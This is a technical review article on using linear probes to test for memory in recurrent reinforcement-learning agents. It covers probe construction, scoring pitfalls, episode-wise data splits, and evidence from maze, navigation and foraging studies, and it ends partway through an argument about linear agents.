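# Linear probes for memory in recurrent reinforcement-learning agents: what they can and cannot show

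## Recurrent agents and how a memory probe is built

A linear probe for memory is a simple statistical model that researchers fit to a trained neural network's internal activity to test whether information about an earlier event can be read from it. Here the networks belong to reinforcement-learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error which actions bring reward. Many of these agents are recurrent, meaning that they carry a vector of numbers, called the hidden state, from one time step to the next. The hidden state is the only place inside the agent that can hold what it saw earlier. If a probe predicts from the hidden state alone what the agent saw fifty steps ago, this is some evidence that the agent remembers it. The strength of that evidence depends on how the researchers built the probe and on what they mean by "remembers".

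The idea of studying a network's hidden states is older than its use on agents. In 1991, Elman tracked the hidden states of a small recurrent network as it processed sentences word by word, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Probing with trained classifiers became common in research on language processing, especially between 2016 and 2019.

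### The cue and the corridor

A task is partially observable when the observation, which is what the agent receives from the environment at one time step, does not reveal the environment's whole state. The standard small example is the T-maze, which Bram Bakker introduced in 2001 to test recurrent agents. The agent starts at the foot of a corridor and sees a cue for left or right. It then walks along the corridor, where every view is alike, and must turn to the side the cue indicated when it reaches the junction. *Tractable Offline Learning of Regular Decision Processes* (2024) uses a version in which each observation is a three-digit binary code: 011 or 110 at the start, 101 everywhere in the corridor and 010 at the junction. The agent therefore receives the same observation at the junction whichever way it should turn.

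Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026), in *ALER*, prove how much memory such a task needs. Suppose K turns are possible, all equally likely whatever the junction looks like, and the agent's memory can take M different values when it decides. Each value can specify at most one turn, so the chance of a correct decision is at most min(1, M/K). An agent without memory has M = 1, so its chance in the T-maze, where K = 2, is at most one half. Their experiments matched the bound in single corridors of 5 and of 10 steps, where a memoryless agent succeeded in 0.50 of the evaluation episodes and a recurrent one in 1.00.

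Practical tasks have the same structure but are less tidy. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) train a simulated drone that sees the direction of its destination for five steps, then flies without it for forty while other aircraft cross its path. A memoryless agent levelled off at a success rate of about 10 per cent with three such aircraft, while the recurrent agent went on to handle ten aircraft.

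A higher reward does not by itself prove that an agent uses memory. In *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025) call a task memory improvable if agents with more information about the state do better than agents with less, other things being roughly equal. Some popular benchmarks do not meet this definition. In simulated walking tasks that hide part of the sensor readings, a recurrent agent with the reduced readings often beat a memoryless agent with all of them, so at least part of its advantage came from something other than recovering what was hidden. This is one reason to examine the network's internal state as well as its reward.

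### Hidden state and belief

At every time step a recurrent network combines its previous hidden state with the new observation:

h_t = f(h_(t−1), o_t)

Training sets the function f, and the agent applies the same f at every step. Many agents also receive their own previous action as input. Each episode, or complete run of the task, begins from the same initial vector, usually all zeros. The policy head is the part of the network that turns the hidden state into action probabilities. In the simplest case it computes softmax(W h_t + b), where W and b are learned numbers and softmax converts scores into probabilities that add up to one. At the junction, o_t is the same for both cues, so the agent's two probabilities can differ between left-cue and right-cue episodes only if h_(t−1) already differed.

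The most common recurrent network in this research, the long short-term memory network or LSTM, passes on two vectors, the hidden state h_t and a cell state c_t. Conrad and colleagues give the standard equations, of which the last two matter most here:

c_t = g_f ⊙ c_(t−1) + g_i ⊙ c̃_t

h_t = g_o ⊙ tanh(c_t)

The sign ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and c̃_t is new content that the network computes from the current observation and the previous hidden state. The network also recomputes the forget gate g_f, the input gate g_i and the output gate g_o at each step, and each gate is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1. If nothing new comes in, an entry keeps 61 per cent of its value over a corridor of 50 steps when its forget gate stays at 0.99, but only about 0.5 per cent when the gate stays at 0.9.

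While the output gate is close to 0, a value can persist in the cell state without showing in the hidden state, h_t, so a probe on h_t would miss it. The value can reappear in h_t when the gate opens at the junction. Conrad and colleagues probe the hidden state, while Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, probe the cell state of an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. A low probe score on one vector does not rule out a high score on the other.

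The theory of partially observable problems supplies a standard for what a hidden state ought to contain. The belief is the probability distribution over the environment's true state, given everything observed and done so far. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, set out how it changes with each action a_t and each new observation. For a finite number of states the rule is

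b_(t+1)(s′) ∝ O(o_(t+1) | s′) · Σ_s T(s′ | s, a_t) b_t(s)

Here T is the probability of moving from state s to state s′, O is the probability of the observation in s′, and ∝ means that we rescale the results to add up to one. In the T-maze, the belief starts at one half for each side. If the cue is correct only 80 per cent of the time, the belief in left is 0.8 after a cue for left. Each corridor view is equally probable under both layouts, so O cancels, and the belief is still 0.8 at the junction fifty steps later.

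The belief is a sufficient summary of the history, so an agent that has it can act as well as one that has stored every past observation and action. It is also updated in the same way as a recurrent hidden state, by combining the old summary with a new observation. Lambrechts and colleagues look for the belief in hidden states because of this parallel. However, an agent does not need to hold all of the belief. Their T-maze with a corridor of length 50 has 102 non-terminal states, so identifying the exact state takes log₂ 102, or about 6.7 bits. Only one of those bits concerns the side of the treasure, and the rest describe the agent's position.

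### Fitting the probe

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method in language research, describes a probing experiment as a combination of the original model, the data used to train it, the probe, and the dataset used to train and test the probe. The probe's score depends on all four. To probe an agent, researchers first choose a variable, which may be the cue, an observation from k steps earlier, or a quantity such as the distance to an obstacle the agent can no longer see.

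The researcher then freezes a checkpoint, a saved copy of the network at some point in its training. If the probe's errors could still adjust the network, training the probe might write the variable into the hidden state. The researcher next runs the frozen agent through many episodes. At each step, after the network has taken in o_t, the researcher records h_t and the variable's true value from the simulator. The researcher should state exactly when h_t is recorded. For example, Bush and colleagues' agent performs three rounds of recurrent computation per time step, and they record after the last.

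For a variable with two values, such as the cue, the usual probe is a logistic regression. It multiplies the hidden state by a weight vector w, adds a constant b and squeezes the result into a probability:

p_i = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h_i + b)))

Fitting means finding the w and b that minimise

−(1/N) Σ_i [y_i log p_i + (1 − y_i) log(1 − p_i)] + λ‖w‖²

over the N recorded steps, where y_i is 1 for one cue and 0 for the other. The first part is large when the probe gives a low probability to the true label. The second part is a penalty on large weights, a form of regularisation, and λ sets its strength. With more than two classes the probe has one weight vector per class and a softmax over the resulting scores.

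For a continuous variable, ridge regression minimises the squared error with the same kind of penalty:

Σ_i (y_i − w·h_i − b)² + λ‖w‖²

Ridge regression has an exact solution for the probe's weights, w = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹Hᵀy. The rows of H are the recorded hidden states and y lists the labels, both with their averages subtracted, while λ is the penalty and I is the identity matrix. Ridge regression can also be used as a classifier if one codes the two classes as −1 and +1 and takes the sign of the prediction. Shchendrigin and colleagues use ridge classifiers for their cue probes, with a fixed penalty of 10.

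The penalty needs tuning because a hidden state may have several hundred entries and the experiment only a few hundred episodes. If λ is too small, the probe fits chance patterns in the training episodes, and if it is too large, the penalty suppresses a real but weak signal. λ must be chosen without using the test data, so a researcher can split the training episodes in two, fit the probe on one part with several values of λ, and keep the value whose probe predicts best on the other part.

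Researchers prefer linear probes for two reasons. First, the policy head normally starts by multiplying the hidden state by a weight matrix, so it could extract a linearly readable variable in that step. Second, a linear probe has little capacity to compute the answer itself. For example, Bush and colleagues' smallest probes have 160 parameters, 32 for each of five classes.

The spread of the scores also needs careful interpretation. Bush and colleagues fit each probe from five random starting points, which shows how stable the fitting is. Those fits should nearly agree, since logistic regression has no misleading local optima. Their agreement does not show whether a second agent, trained from scratch on the same task, would have the same representation. Shchendrigin and colleagues begin to answer that question by repeating their probes on three separately trained agents.

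### Scores and how they mislead

Accuracy is the share of correct predictions, and it misleads when one class is common. Bush and colleagues train a probe to predict, for each square of the Sokoban board, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, or "never" if the agent won't step onto it again. Most squares belong to the class "never". If that class made up 90 per cent of the data, a probe that always answered "never" would be 90 per cent accurate even though it ignored its input.

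They therefore report macro F1. For each class, precision is the share of the probe's predictions of that class that are right, recall is the share of the class's true cases that the probe finds, and F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Macro F1 is the plain average over classes. A probe that always answers "never" has an F1 of 0.95 for that class and 0 for the other four, so its macro F1 is 0.19. Macro F1 counts a class with a dozen examples as much as one with thousands, so a few lucky guesses can change the result. It also lacks a fixed chance level, unlike balanced accuracy, which Shchendrigin and colleagues use. Balanced accuracy is the average of the recalls, and its chance level is one divided by the number of classes.

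AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. It does not depend on how common the classes are, which is convenient but can mislead when one class is rare. If a variable is true at one step in a hundred, and a probe flags 90 per cent of the true cases and 10 per cent of the false ones, its AUC is about 0.9, but only one flag in twelve is right. AUC also ignores the threshold. If all hidden states drift in one direction along the corridor, a probe may classify every late step as "left" and have an accuracy of one half, but still have an AUC of 1.0 because it ranks every left-cue episode above the others.

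For continuous variables, the usual score is R-squared, which is 1 minus the ratio of the probe's squared error to the squared error of always predicting the average. A score of zero means the probe does no better than predicting the average, and the score can be negative on held-out data. Conrad and colleagues use a similar score, 1 minus the mean squared error after rescaling each target to unit variance. Their scores for the drone's current position are between 0.80 and 0.86, and a score of 0.80 still means a typical error of 0.45 standard deviations. R-squared also depends on how much the target varies. A probe that is typically wrong by 1 metre scores 0.96 if the agent's positions have a standard deviation of 5 metres, but 0.36 if the agent stays in a small area and the standard deviation is 1.25 metres.

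### Splitting by episode

A probe's score is meaningful only on data that the probe was not trained on. Here, individual time steps are the wrong unit for splitting data into training and test sets, because consecutive hidden states in an episode are nearly alike and the cue label is the same throughout the episode. If a researcher randomly assigns 80 per cent of steps to training and 20 per cent to testing, a test step in the middle of an episode has at least one immediate neighbour in the training set 96 per cent of the time.

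A constructed example shows how splitting the data by step can inflate a probe's score. An agent with 128 hidden units has completely forgotten the cue, and the data consist of 100 episodes of 40 corridor steps each. Its hidden state stays almost constant within an episode but differs a little between episodes, say because the colour of the walls varies. An 80/20 split of the 4,000 steps puts about 32 steps from each episode in training and 8 in testing. In 128 dimensions, a flat boundary can divide any 100 points in general position into any two groups, so a lightly penalised probe can use the wall colours to memorise the cue for all 100 episodes. It then scores close to 100 per cent on the test steps, because they come from the same episodes. If the data are instead split by episode, with 80 for training and 20 for testing, the wall colours of the test episodes are absent from the training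 data and the score falls to about 50 per cent.

The split also determines how confident we can be in a score. Twenty held-out episodes contain twenty independent cues, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 11 percentage points. Treating the 800 steps in those episodes as independent would understate the standard error as less than 2 points.

Researchers now usually split their data by episode. Conrad and colleagues train their probes on 250 randomly generated scenarios and test them on 250 others. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026), a study of networks that predict how an environment will change, holds out 20 per cent of its episodes. Any other step that learns from data must also be fitted only on the training episodes. *T4CT* (2026) tests robot policies that must reach for a cube of a cued colour. To classify the memory from one episode, it fits the rescaling,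 the reduction to 32 dimensions and the classifier only on other episodes. The probe still identifies the cue with an accuracy of at least 0.97, compared with 0.2 by chance.

A shuffled-label control, which trains the same probe on randomly permuted labels, can expose a leak, but only if the labels are permuted by whole episodes. In the constructed case, permuting them step by step breaks the link between neighbouring steps, so accuracy falls to 50 per cent even with the faulty split, and the leak stays hidden. Permuting them by episode preserves the link, and the faulty split still gives nearly 100 per cent, far above the chance level expected from a sound split. In mazes with several corridors in a row, Shchendrigin and colleagues decode the previous corridor's cue from the hidden state with a balanced accuracy of 0.99 while holding the current cue fixed, compared with 0.48 for shuffled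 labels.

In the simplest T-maze, with a fixed corridor length and an agent that always takes its most probable action, only two different episodes are possible, one for each cue. Every held-out episode is therefore a copy of a training episode, and any difference between the agent's hidden states in the two episodes, however small, gives the probe a perfect score. Randomizing the corridor length or varying the agent's views fixes this by making held-out episodes differ from the training episodes.

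### Which steps and which episodes

A memory probe should be scored only on steps after the cue has disappeared, because predicting a visible cue from the hidden state requires no memory. If the cue is visible for the first five steps of a ten-step corridor and the agent forgets it as soon as it disappears, the probe still averages 0.75 accuracy when scored on all ten steps, with perfect accuracy on the first five and chance accuracy (0.5) on the rest.

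An average over those later steps can also mislead. Suppose a probe reads the cue perfectly for the first 40 steps of a 50-step corridor and is at chance for the last ten. Its average score is 0.90, but it is at chance at the junction, the only place where the agent needs the cue. A probe that scores 0.90 at every step on a second agent has the same average, but it can still usually read the cue at the junction. A delay curve, which plots the score against the number of steps since the cue was last visible, shows the difference.

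Studies differ in how well probes recover information as time passes. In corridors of 50 steps, Shchendrigin and colleagues read the current cue from the hidden state with a score of 1.00 at all five positions they tested, from the first step to the junction. Conrad and colleagues find that scores decline for a drone's past position and its past distance to the nearest aircraft, from between 0.72 and 0.84 for values ten steps earlier to between 0.55 and 0.64 for values thirty steps earlier. The comparison is limited because the drone's position changes slowly, so its past position can be partly inferred from its present one, whereas the cue can't be inferred from anything in the corridor.

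Anyone who draws such a curve must also decide whether to fit a new probe at each delay or reuse the same one. Shchendrigin and colleagues did both across corridor lengths. A probe for the current cue, fitted in corridors of 20 steps, still scored 0.95 in corridors of 50. A probe for the previous corridor's cue fell to 0.52 in the same test. A new probe fitted at the longer length reached 0.98, so the hidden state still held the information, but in a different direction.

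Longer episodes supply more data points, so they have more influence on a probe unless the points are weighted. In one of Shchendrigin and colleagues' mazes, a direct walk takes about ten steps, and the environment cuts off an episode after 200. One episode in which the agent lingers in the corridor can therefore supply as many data points as twenty direct walks. Giving every episode the same total weight, in both the fit and the score, removes this imbalance.

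The policy that generates the episodes determines which histories occur, and so which hidden states the probe is applied to. *Explain My Surprise* (2022) describes a task in which a coloured column shows which items bring reward. The designers expected that the agent would have to remember the colour once the column was out of sight, but an agent without memory learned to keep the column in view at all times, so a probe on its network could have predicted the colour at every step.

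Lambrechts and colleagues tested how far their measurements depended on the policy. They used a neural estimator, not a linear probe, to measure how much information the hidden states shared with the belief, and they reran their agents with increasing amounts of random action. This information still grew during training, even when all actions were random, but the hidden states held less of it as behaviour became more random, because a network learns to summarise the kinds of history it was trained on.

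Selecting episodes by their outcome has a similar effect. In a maze where floor markers can reverse the meaning of the cue, Shchendrigin and colleagues decoded the required turn from the hidden state with a score of 0.70 over all episodes and 0.87 over successful ones. In a successful episode, the agent takes the required turn, so the probe can score well by detecting the upcoming action. However, the size of the increase is puzzling. These agents had a success rate of 1.00 on 300 other episodes, which should leave few failures to exclude. For some variables, the policy also determines the labels. Bush and colleagues' probes predict where the agent will go next, so a checkpoint that behaves differently needs its own dataset.

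### Four meanings of "the agent remembers"

After scoring the probe, a researcher may write that the agent remembers the cue. That statement could mean any of four claims, each of which needs different evidence.

The cue is decodable if a trained probe predicts it from held-out hidden states better than chance. A sound probe score shows only that the hidden state and the cue share information, I(h_t; c) > 0. An agent that walks along the left wall after a left cue meets this condition just by seeing the wall beside it, even if it doesn't remember the cue.

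An agent retains the cue if its hidden state carries information about the cue that the current observation does not provide, that is, if I(h_t; c | o_t) > 0. The wall-following agent does not meet this condition if its view of the wall accounts for everything the probe decodes. Training a probe on the observation alone can help to check this.

Showing that an agent retains the cue because of training requires a comparison with an untrained network. A recurrent network with random weights also mixes each observation into its hidden state, and the effect can last for some steps.

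The agent uses the cue if changing the retained information, and nothing else, changes what the agent does now or later. Later actions matter in the corridor, where the agent should walk on whatever the cue was, and the stored side makes a difference only at the junction. According to Belinkov, probes have difficulty showing use because researchers train the model and the probe in separate steps, and fitting the probe ignores what the model does with the representation. Only an intervention on the hidden state tests use directly.

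These claims cannot be ranked so that each one implies those below it. A policy may rely on a trace of the cue that random weights would also have preserved, so the cue is used although training did not create the memory. An agent may also store the cue in a form that no linear probe can read and still turn the right way at the junction. Conversely, training the network with an extra objective to reconstruct old observations can make the hidden state store the cue reliably even though the policy head does not use it.

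## The case that a readable hidden state is a memory

The case for treating a successful probe as evidence of memory starts from the agent's behaviour. An agent that reliably turns the correct way at the end of a T-maze must carry the cue in its hidden state, because the junction looks the same whatever the cue was. So the agent's success gives us reason to expect the cue in the hidden state before a probe recovers it.

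### What success requires of the hidden state

For a simple policy head, the argument even predicts that the information will be linearly readable. Such a head gives each turn its own weights and constant, so the agent prefers left to right whenever

(w_left − w_right)·h_t + (b_left − b_right) > 0

A linear policy head is itself a linear classifier of the hidden state. If the agent always takes its highest-scoring action and always turns correctly, this classifier identifies the cue perfectly at the junction, and a linear probe with enough data should be able to match it. This holds only at the junction. Ten steps earlier, the agent walks forward regardless of the cue, so the network could hold the cue in a form that becomes linearly readable only later. A policy head with several layers could also read a cue that no linear probe can.

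In the theory of partially observable problems, the belief is a sufficient summary of the history, so we might expect a network that learns to estimate future reward well to learn something like it. But Nayebi (2026) points out in *What Capable Agents Must Know* that the classical results show only that an agent can act optimally by using a belief, not that it has to.

Nayebi proves results in the other direction, for agents that do well on average without being perfect. The proofs treat a decision as a bet between two outcomes. Let V be the agent's chance of success and V* the best achievable chance, and define the regret as δ = 1 − V/V*. If the better bet succeeds with probability ½ + m, the worse one succeeds with probability ½ − m, and the agent places the worse bet with probability w, then

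δ = w · 4m / (1 + 2m)

In a T-maze whose cue is correct 80 per cent of the time, m is 0.3 and the regret is 0.75w. If an agent's hidden state at the junction is the same after both cues, the agent must turn left with the same probability, q, after both. It therefore makes the worse turn with probability 1 − q after a left cue and q after a right cue. These probabilities average one half, so its average regret is 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. Any agent with a lower average regret must have hidden states that distinguish the two cues.

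This reasoning applies only to distinctions that the task tests. The agent does not need to remember the colour of a wall that never affects its reward. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends a theorem about reconstructing an environment's dynamics from a capable agent's choices, and describes an extreme case in which every state produces the same observation. The optimal policy then does not depend on the dynamics, so nobody could recover them from it.

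*When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) directly tested whether success and a readable state go together. The agents use a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM that passes on only one vector. Each task is a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a few states according to the symbols it receives. In one task, the symbols are binary digits, and the agent earns a reward if the finished number is divisible by 3. The agent chooses about half of the digits, and the rest are random. It sees every digit but must keep track of the remainder so far on its own.

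Because the automaton is known, Allchin could calculate the best achievable return exactly by working backwards from the last step. Allchin then used a linear probe to try to read the remainder from the network. With a weak learning algorithm, the agents earned 0.51 of the best return, about the same as random play (0.48), and the probe's accuracy was only 0.02 higher than always guessing the most common state would give. Five times as much training raised the return to 0.95 and the probe's advantage to 0.34. In another task, where the agent had to track whether the number of 1s was even or odd, the longer training improved neither the return nor the probe's advantage.

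Allchin also examined 103 automata in which no symbol ever sends two different states to the same next state, so an early mistake in tracking never corrects itself. The state probe failed on 86 of them, but most of those agents also earned little reward. In rare cases, an agent earned high reward without a readable state, so in tasks like these we can usually, but not always, infer a linearly readable state from success.

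### Information that follows the task

Lambrechts and colleagues had looked for the same connection in 2022, with the belief as their target. They trained their agents by recurrent Q-learning, in which a network estimates the total future reward from each action, giving later rewards less weight. Training moves each estimate towards the reward just received plus the network's highest estimate for the next step. This objective does not include the belief. Lambrechts and colleagues tried five types of recurrent network, including the LSTM and the GRU, and trained each four times per task.

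They measured the mutual information between the hidden state h and the belief b, which is the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Their estimator is a second neural network, T, which receives real pairs of h and b from the same moment and shuffled pairs from different moments. Its training maximises

E_real[T(h, b)] − log E_shuffled[exp T(h, b)]

With unlimited data, this quantity cannot exceed the true mutual information for any choice of T, so it is a lower bound. An estimate from finite data can still be too high or too low. The estimator also detects nonlinear as well as linear dependence, so a high value does not show that a linear probe could read the belief.

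In the T-maze with a corridor of length 50, the best agents reached about 6.5 bits, close to the maximum of 6.67. The agent's position can account for at most log₂ 51, or 5.67 bits. If the estimate is accurate, the hidden state therefore holds at least 0.83 of the one bit about the treasure's side. The same subtraction gives a weaker bound for a corridor of length 100, where the best agents reached about 7.0 bits out of 7.66. Position can account for up to 6.66 of those bits, which leaves at least 0.34 about the side.

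Agents with more information also tended to get higher returns. In the shorter maze, no network with less than 5 bits reached the maximum return, and the correlation between information and return was 0.82. It was 0.53 in the longer maze and 0.55 in a version where 30 per cent of moves went in a random direction. The correlations were similar, at 0.59 and 0.60, in two versions of Mountain Hike, a task in which the agent climbs towards a summit using only a noisy reading of its altitude. In the harder version, the agent starts without knowing which way it is facing.

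These correlations pool measurements taken throughout training. Information and return both rise with training, so return would correlate with almost anything else that training improves. Comparing network types at the same stage of training avoids part of this problem. In the shorter maze, the LSTM lagged behind the other types in both information and return.

The best evidence comes from an experiment with irrelevant variables. Lambrechts and colleagues added one or four variables that drifted at random and did not affect the reward, and gave the agent a noisy reading of each at every step. As the GRU agents trained, their hidden states held more information about the relevant part of the belief and less about the irrelevant part. Both trends continued long after the agents had reached the best policy.

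With training, information about the relevant quantities rose and information about the irrelevant ones fell. This suggests that training favoured information that helps to predict reward, as we would expect from the argument from success. If the network had only become better at preserving whatever enters it, or if training had only enlarged its internal signals so that the estimator detected everything more easily, information about the irrelevant quantities should have risen too.

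There were exceptions. With four irrelevant quantities, the hidden state still held more information about them than about the maze, because there was more to know about them. In one type of network, the bistable recurrent cell, irrelevant information did not fall even with only one such quantity. That network also did badly at the task when there were four, and its relevant information did not rise, so its failure at least fits the general pattern.

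The experiment also doesn't test memory alone, because the network receives a fresh reading of each irrelevant quantity at every step. With the drift and noise that Lambrechts and colleagues chose, the best running estimate gives about 62 per cent of its weight to the newest reading and 38 per cent to everything before it. Some of the fall may therefore reflect how the network treats its current input rather than what it keeps from the past.

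In the T-maze, Lambrechts and colleagues' results support the claim that agents retain the cue, because no observation after the first reveals the treasure's side. This is less clear in Mountain Hike, where the current altitude reading already carries information about the agent's position. The results also support the claim that training produced the information in the hidden state. The growth in this information also appeared under fully random actions, so a changing policy could not by itself explain it. The researchers did not alter the hidden state, so their only evidence that agents use the information is its correlation with return.

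*Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, a 2023 study motivated by animal learning, trained recurrent networks only to estimate future reward. Their activity came to encode belief information, but only when the networks were large enough.

High mutual information also does not show whether the belief can be reconstructed from the hidden state. In 2025, *Echo of Bayes* probed the hidden states of recurrent networks trained in two partially observable environments and reconstructed probability distributions that closely matched the true beliefs. The researchers knew the true state, although the agent did not. A close match does not require an elaborate network. *Linear Recurrent Networks Approximate Optimal Filtering in Hidden Markov Models* reports that even purely linear recurrent networks can come close to the optimal belief update.

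*Echo of Bayes* shows that a probe can reconstruct the belief from the hidden state. This is harder than decoding a single cue, because the probe must also recover how uncertain the agent should be. The more of the belief one could reconstruct from the current observation alone, the less this result supports retention.

### Navigation without sight

*Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) uses a task where, unlike in a T-maze, it is not obvious what the agent should store. The agents travel to a given point in simulated copies of real houses, without vision or touch. At each step, the agent receives the location of the goal, its own position and heading relative to the start, and its previous action. It cannot sense walls, even when it hits one.

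The agents reached the goal in 95.1 per cent of episodes, in houses they had never encountered in training, while agents without memory almost never did. The agents with memory took routes that were far from ideal. They averaged 62.9 per cent on efficiency, which the researchers calculated by multiplying success by the ratio of the shortest possible path to the path taken. They spent much of their time following walls.

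The study used a linear probe to test whether the agent registers collisions. The probe used the LSTM's hidden and cell states, 3,072 numbers in all, to predict whether the last action had ended in a collision, and it was 98 per cent accurate on held-out data. The researchers then refitted it with a penalty that drives most weights to zero and kept only the ten units with the largest weights. Accuracy with those ten units was still 96 per cent.

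To recognise a collision, the agent must notice that it tried to move forward and did not get as far as usual. This requires knowing its previous position, which the current observation does not include. The probe is therefore evidence that the agent retains information, but only over a single step. The researchers compared the probe's accuracy with the 50 per cent expected from random guessing, which is a lenient standard if collisions are much less common than other steps.

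A different test provides the evidence for longer memory. Wijmans and colleagues limited the agent to its last k observations by resetting the LSTM to zero and replaying only those observations before each action. Performance improved until k reached about 1,000 steps, in which an agent travels 89 metres on average. This is evidence that the agent uses older information, because it navigated worse without it. But the test removes everything older than k steps at once, so it can't show which information mattered.

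The figure of 1,000 steps is also approximate. After a reset, the network processes a route that seems to begin in the middle of the house, and the agent might not have chosen those actions if it had started there. Some of the loss may therefore come from unfamiliar input. The researchers also trained new agents under a fixed limit, and these performed better than the original agent did under the same limit. Even so, agents trained with a limit of 256 steps, the longest the researchers could manage, did not match the agent with unlimited memory.

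### Transplanting the memory

Wijmans and colleagues next tested whether one agent's memory of a journey could help another agent. After the first agent reached the goal, they copied its final hidden and cell states into a second agent placed at the original starting point. The second agent had the same architecture, but they had trained it separately to navigate with transplanted memories. Its efficiency was 85.0 per cent, compared with 62.9 per cent for the first agent.

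Only part of this gain came from the memory. The researchers ran two controls. In one, the second agent began with an empty memory, and in the other, it received the memory of an untrained network that they had moved along the same route. With the trained agent's memory, the second agent scored about 13 percentage points higher in efficiency and 4 points higher in success rate than in either control. The remaining 9 points or so of the efficiency gain came from other sources. For example, the second agent attempted only journeys that the first had completed, and leaving out the failures would by itself raise the first agent's efficiency to about 66 per cent.

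An untrained network with random weights, exposed to the same route, gave no benefit, which supports the claim that training created the useful information. The transplanted memory was equally useful for the journey back from the goal to the start, so it was more than a list of actions to repeat. When the first agent had taken an inefficient route, the second agent also passed through places the first had not visited, on average 0.32 metres from the earlier route.

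The experiment does not show that the first agent used this information. The second agent learned in training to extract whatever was helpful from the transplanted states, so it acted as a powerful decoder that output a route. Swapping hidden states between episodes of a single agent, without further training, would test more directly what that agent does with them.

The researchers also trained ordinary decoders, but these were nonlinear networks, which can compute more on their own than a linear probe can. One decoder used the agent's final memory to produce a floor plan of the area near the route. The overlap between its plans and the true ones, measured as the shared area divided by the combined area, averaged 32.5 per cent. Plans decoded from an untrained network's memory averaged 12.5 per cent. Since both decoders could learn what houses generally look like, the difference between their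 scores is better evidence of a learned memory than the quality of any single plan.

The result did not clearly hold for agents with a depth camera. The untrained network's memory gave slightly better plans than the trained agent's by the same measure of overlap (42.9 against 40.1 per cent), but the trained agent's memory was better by class-balanced accuracy (61.8 against 53.1 per cent). An agent that can see the walls has less need to remember them, so no firm prediction follows from the argument from success here.

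Another decoder estimated where the agent had been up to 256 steps earlier. For positions 100 steps back, its average error was 1.0 metre, compared with 3.2 metres when it received a memory from a different journey. Its errors were larger for detours, where the agent had left its route and come back in a rough loop. Wijmans and colleagues conclude that the agent forgets detours because they do not help it reach the goal.

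If so, this would parallel the decline in information about irrelevant variables. However, a decoder that used only the agent's current position, and produced a fairly direct route from the start, would also misplace the detours. The second agent's tendency to skip the detours is also inconclusive, since an agent that remembered a dead end perfectly would have good reason to avoid it.

### A foraging agent and its sense of position

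*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) applied the approach to a more open-ended task. The agent, a GRU with 512 units, moves around an arena of 96 by 96 squares and sees only a 9 by 11 window around itself. It must find food and water, sleep and escape predators, and the arena's layout changes with each episode. Food patches run low as the agent eats, so it has to leave them and come back later. Agents without recurrence survived for much less time.

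The trained agents first explored in widening loops and then moved more directly between patches they had already found. Simmons-Edler and colleagues used a regression to analyse 7,978 decisions to return to a patch, based on the agent's situation 50 steps before it ate there. The agents preferred patches that they had visited recently and where they had seen more cows, their source of food. This suggests that the agents use memories of patches that are out of view. But the regression had no term for distance, and a recently visited patch is often nearby, so proximity may explain part of the preference without any memory of the visit.

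The researchers used ridge regression to fit linear decoders to the agent's hidden state. Each decoder predicted the displacement between the agent's current position and its position a fixed number of steps earlier or later. The predictions beat a baseline of average displacement up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and the future, and improved between early and late training. The researchers take this as a sign of both memory and planning.

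A running estimate of the current position could produce some of this result. The arena is bounded, so an agent near its eastern edge was probably further west 50 steps ago and will probably be further west 50 steps from now. If positions 50 steps apart have a correlation of 0.6 and are equally spread out, the current position alone predicts 20 per cent of the variance in the agent's displacement over the past or next 50 steps. Tracking position is still a form of memory, since the window usually does not show where in the arena the agent is, but it is much simpler than a record of past locations or a plan for future ones.

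The decoders were trained on the first 75 per cent of each episode and tested on the last 25 per cent. This is less strict than splitting by episode, because the training and test data come from the same arenas. However, one decoder works across many arenas, which makes it less likely that the decoders only memorised features of each arena.

Besides earning reward, the agent had a second training objective, which was to output its position relative to its starting point. The error in this output adjusted the same hidden state that the policy used. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan, 2026), a later article about the study, describes this as the only change made to the agent specifically for the task. Without the second objective, the decoders' accuracy fell to chance.

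The readable position therefore came from training, but from training with an objective that explicitly targeted it. Agents trained on reward alone did not develop it, though they moved in broadly similar patterns and did worse only in large arenas. They may have stored position in a form that a linear decoder misses, or navigated using other information. The comparison is also weak evidence that the original agent used its position estimate, because removing a training objective can change the whole network. A test of whether the agent used the estimate would change only the stored position.

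## The case that decoding shows only what is available

Researchers train a probe to predict labels from the agent's hidden states, using labels that the agent never received. If a researcher recorded the hidden states and then replaced the policy head's weights with random numbers, the probe's score would not change. On this view, a good score shows that the cue is available in the hidden state, but the agent may not use it. Language researchers have met the same problem. Belinkov notes that probes can recover properties that do not help with the model's training task.

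### A direction that never reaches the actions

For a linear recurrent agent, we can state exactly when stored information has no effect. Suppose the hidden state follows

h_(t+1) = A h_t + B o_t

and the action scores are C h_t. The matrix A carries the old hidden state forward, B writes the new observation into it, and C is the policy head. Adding the same number to every score leaves the action probabilities unchanged, so let C h_t stand for the differences between scores, such as left minus right.

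Now add a vector e to the hidden state at one moment and change nothing else. The score differences change at once by C e. One step later, the term B o_t is the same with and without the edit, so the two hidden states differ by A e and the score differences by C A e. After k steps the change is C A^k e. The direction e therefore never affects behaviour if and only if

C A^k e = 0 for every k = 0, 1, 2, …

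The agent's actions influence its later observations, but this does not give e another way to affect behaviour. As long as every change so far has been zero, the agent has acted as it would have without the edit, so it receives the same observations. The action probabilities change at the first k that gives a nonzero result, if the episode lasts that long. An agent that always takes its highest-scoring action may need a larger edit before its choice changes.

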